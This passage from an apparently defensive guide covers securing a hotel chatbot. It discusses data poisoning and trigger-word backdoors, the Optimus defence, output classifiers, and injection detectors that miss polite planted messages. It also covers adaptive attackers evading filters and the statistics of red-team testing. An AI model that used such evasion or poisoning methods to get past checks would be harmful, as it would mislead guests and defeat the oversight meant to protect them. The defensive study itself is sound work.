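Developers must also decide what counts as a record. If ε is 1 for each conversation, a guest with ten conversations has a combined ε of 10, which guarantees almost no privacy. The hotel should treat everything from one guest as a single record.

The noise makes the model less accurate, and a smaller ε requires more noise. Accuracy is likely to drop first on rare but useful facts, such as how to reach the hotel by night bus. The size of the loss depends on the model and the amount of data, so the hotel would have to train the generator at several values of ε and compare the canary results and the quality of the replies.

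Differential privacy gives little protection against poisoning by a group, because limiting the effect of one record puts almost no limit on the combined effect of 250. Xu and colleagues describe DP-SynRAG, which creates an artificial collection with a privacy guarantee. This could work for general patterns in guest complaints, but guest profiles need permission checks instead, because the assistant has to know that a particular guest has a nut allergy.

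### Training on conversations that may contain abuse

Developers can filter toxic examples out of the training data, but filters miss some of them. *Optimus* adds two steps. First, a language model with safety training flags suspicious examples, and the developers replace each flagged reply with a polite one instead of deleting the example. Second, after training the chatbot on the edited data, they use the pairs of toxic and polite replies for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the polite reply in each pair more probable and the toxic one less probable.

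The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The table shows how often the model gave toxic replies to toxic messages. "Offensive" covers insults, threats and hate speech. "Harder to spot" covers agreeing with abuse, biased opinions, and ignoring signs that a user is at risk.

| Training | Offensive, 30% of the data poisoned | Harder to spot, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
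| Clean data | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Poisoned data, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Filter only | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Filter and polite replacements | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Replacements and DPO | 1.2% | 3.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the replacements, which teach the model how to respond to abusive users. All the true rates are probably higher, because the classifier that scored the replies caught only about 60% of toxic text.

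In the test on harder-to-spot abuse, training took 2.5 hours instead of 1.2, not counting the time needed to write the replacements. Perplexity on harmless conversations also rose, from 4.27 with clean data to 6.22 in the offensive test. (With poisoned data and no defence it was 5.31.)

*Optimus* tolerates some filter errors, but when the filter caught only 15% of the replies that agreed with abuse, the model still gave toxic replies 46% of the time. Against the trigger-word attack by Weeks and colleagues, the full *Optimus* defence cut the success rate from 62% to 0.04%, compared with 16% for their own filter. *Optimus* is designed only to stop toxicity, so a polite reply with false bank details would probably get through.

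### Checking messages and replies

In *adversarial training*, developers add attacks to the training data, along with the replies the chatbot should give. This helped with typing mistakes and near misses in the earlier tests, but a model may improve only on the kinds of attack it has seen. Developers should therefore leave some kinds of attack out of the training data and use them for testing. They should also test the chatbot on ordinary messages, since people liked Niu and Bansal's chatbot less after it was trained on negation.

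An output classifier checks each reply before the user sees it, and the developers have to decide what happens when it flags one. One option is to replace every flagged reply with a standard sentence that changes the subject, but Mehrabi and colleagues found that people rated such replies as poorly related to the conversation. For example, a guest who complains about a flooded room would get a suggestion to talk about something else instead of help.

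An alternative defence found the words that had made the reply toxic, then the words in the user's message that had led to them. It hid those words from the chatbot, which then generated another reply. This removed every toxic reply, according to the classifier that guided the defence. In a larger test on GPT-2 with 100,000 opening lines, toxic outputs fell by 81% according to the guiding classifier, but by only 31% and 23% according to two others. Some of the improvement was specific to the guiding classifier, so testers should always score replies with a different one.

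For some errors, a simple rule works better than a classifier. The hotel can keep a list of its real bank accounts and block any reply that contains another account number. The rule has to match the different ways of writing a number, and it won't catch a false statement about the deposit. But it protects against the translator, a poisoned generator and a planted memory, because it doesn't depend on how the false number got into the reply.

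### Testing against attackers who know the defence

A defence often looks more effective when the attacker doesn't know about it. An *adaptive* attacker studies the defence and designs the attack to avoid it. According to Xu and colleagues, researchers have tested few RAG defences against adaptive attackers.

The results can change a lot, as they did when the attacker reworded the abuse to get past Weeks and colleagues' filter. When Torres and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to look for prompt injections, it detected 85% of the planted messages that used commanding language but only 6% of the polite ones.

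*Optimus* withstood attacks better. One attacker with full access to the filter reduced the share of toxic examples the filter caught by 52 percentage points, but the finished model still gave toxic replies only 7.9% of the time because the defence doesn't depend on the filter alone. Another attacker caused the language model that wrote the polite replacements to write toxic ones, which raised the rate to 17.3%, compared with 50% without the defence.

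*RAGSentinel* also reports low success rates for attackers who know the whole system, but it assumes they can't query the hidden model it uses to compare passages. It leaves the stronger attack, in which they can query that model, as an open problem. AM-Sentry's results come only from attackers who were unaware of it.

The hotel should give its testers the defence's code, settings and thresholds, and a private copy of the assistant to practise on. It should decide in advance how much time and how many messages they can use. If the testers find nothing, the report should state what they knew, what they tried and how many attempts they made, because "no successful attacks" could otherwise mean that they tried for an afternoon or for a month. The report should also state how the defence affects waiting times and the answers to ordinary questions.

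### What no failures in 3,000 tests means

Suppose testers send a chatbot 3,000 messages chosen at random from real chats and find no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)^3,000

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives roughly the same limit. For a service with 50,000 chats a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 50 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the testers would need 150,000 tests without a failure.

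The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and are independent of each other. If the testers took 150 messages and reworded each one 20 times, they would have 3,000 tests but only 150 independent messages. In the worst case, the limit would be about 2%.

It also holds only if the judge detects every failure. If a classifier catches only 60% of them, as in the *Optimus* experiments, the limit rises to about 0.17%, or 83 failures a day.

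A chatbot can do well overall and still do badly on one subject. If 2% of guests' questions are about deposits, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 60 of them. Even if the chatbot passes all 60 tests, its failure rate on deposit questions could still be as high as about 5%, so the hotel should test that subject separately.

After a repair, developers can rerun the old test messages to confirm that it worked, but they need new messages to estimate the failure rate. If the first run finds three failures and the second finds none, the repair may work only for those three messages.

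None of these calculations applies to an attacker who searches for failures. Suppose only one possible message in a billion makes the assistant give false bank details. A random test of 3,000 messages has about a three-in-a-million chance of including one, and is also unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger. An attacker who finds such a message or knows the trigger can send it repeatedly, and the assistant may fail every time.

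Within its stated limits, a proof like RobustRAG's holds for any wording of the planted passage that an attacker's search could find, but only for the questions that the program has checked. The 38% result came from 100 questions, so the share among all similar questions could be between about 29% and 48%.

The hotel should decide before testing how many failures it can accept. A few wrong answers about pool hours each month may be tolerable, so a random test with a suitable failure limit would be enough for those. No realistic number of random tests could rule out false bank details, so the hotel also needs the account-number rule and a test by people who know how it works. Testing is enough for a release when the random results meet the hotel's limits, the informed testers have used their full budget, and every serious failure they found has been fixed.

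### What the hotel should retest after a change

A test result applies only to the version that the testers examined. Rerunning everything after each edit would take too long, so the hotel can match the tests to the change:

| Change | What to test again | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
| New generator, instructions or decoding settings | New random messages; forced and abusive replies; planted notes; requests for stored text | Failures exceed the limit, or any reply gives false bank details |
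| New selector | Typing mistakes, added "not", near misses and planted replies; the minimum score; all stored embeddings, which the new model must compute again | A question about safety, allergies or payments gets a new wrong reply |
| New or edited replies, including translations | Private details; approval by a second person; questions close to the new entry, to see which older replies it displaces | An account number isn't on the approved list, or a wrong reply now ranks first |
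| New memory software, profile fields or sources of notes | Marked guest records for every type of user; notes copied from a stranger's email; deleted profiles | A forbidden record reaches the generator, even if the reply doesn't reveal it |
| Retraining every three months | Sources and limits per account; canaries and held-back guests; polite and hostile messages; possible triggers in whole conversations | Real details score clearly above held-back ones, or the new model misbehaves where the old one didn't |
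| New filter, or a newly published attack on a similar system | Attacks by testers who know the defence; ordinary questions that the filter might block | A serious attack succeeds, or too many guests lose a useful answer |

A new base model requires both the first and fifth rows, because the developers have to repeat the fine-tuning on the hotel's conversations. Correcting a spelling in the pool hours requires only the third. The hotel should record each result with the versions of the models, settings, filters and stores it applies to, and keep the previous release ready in case a failure appears after launch.
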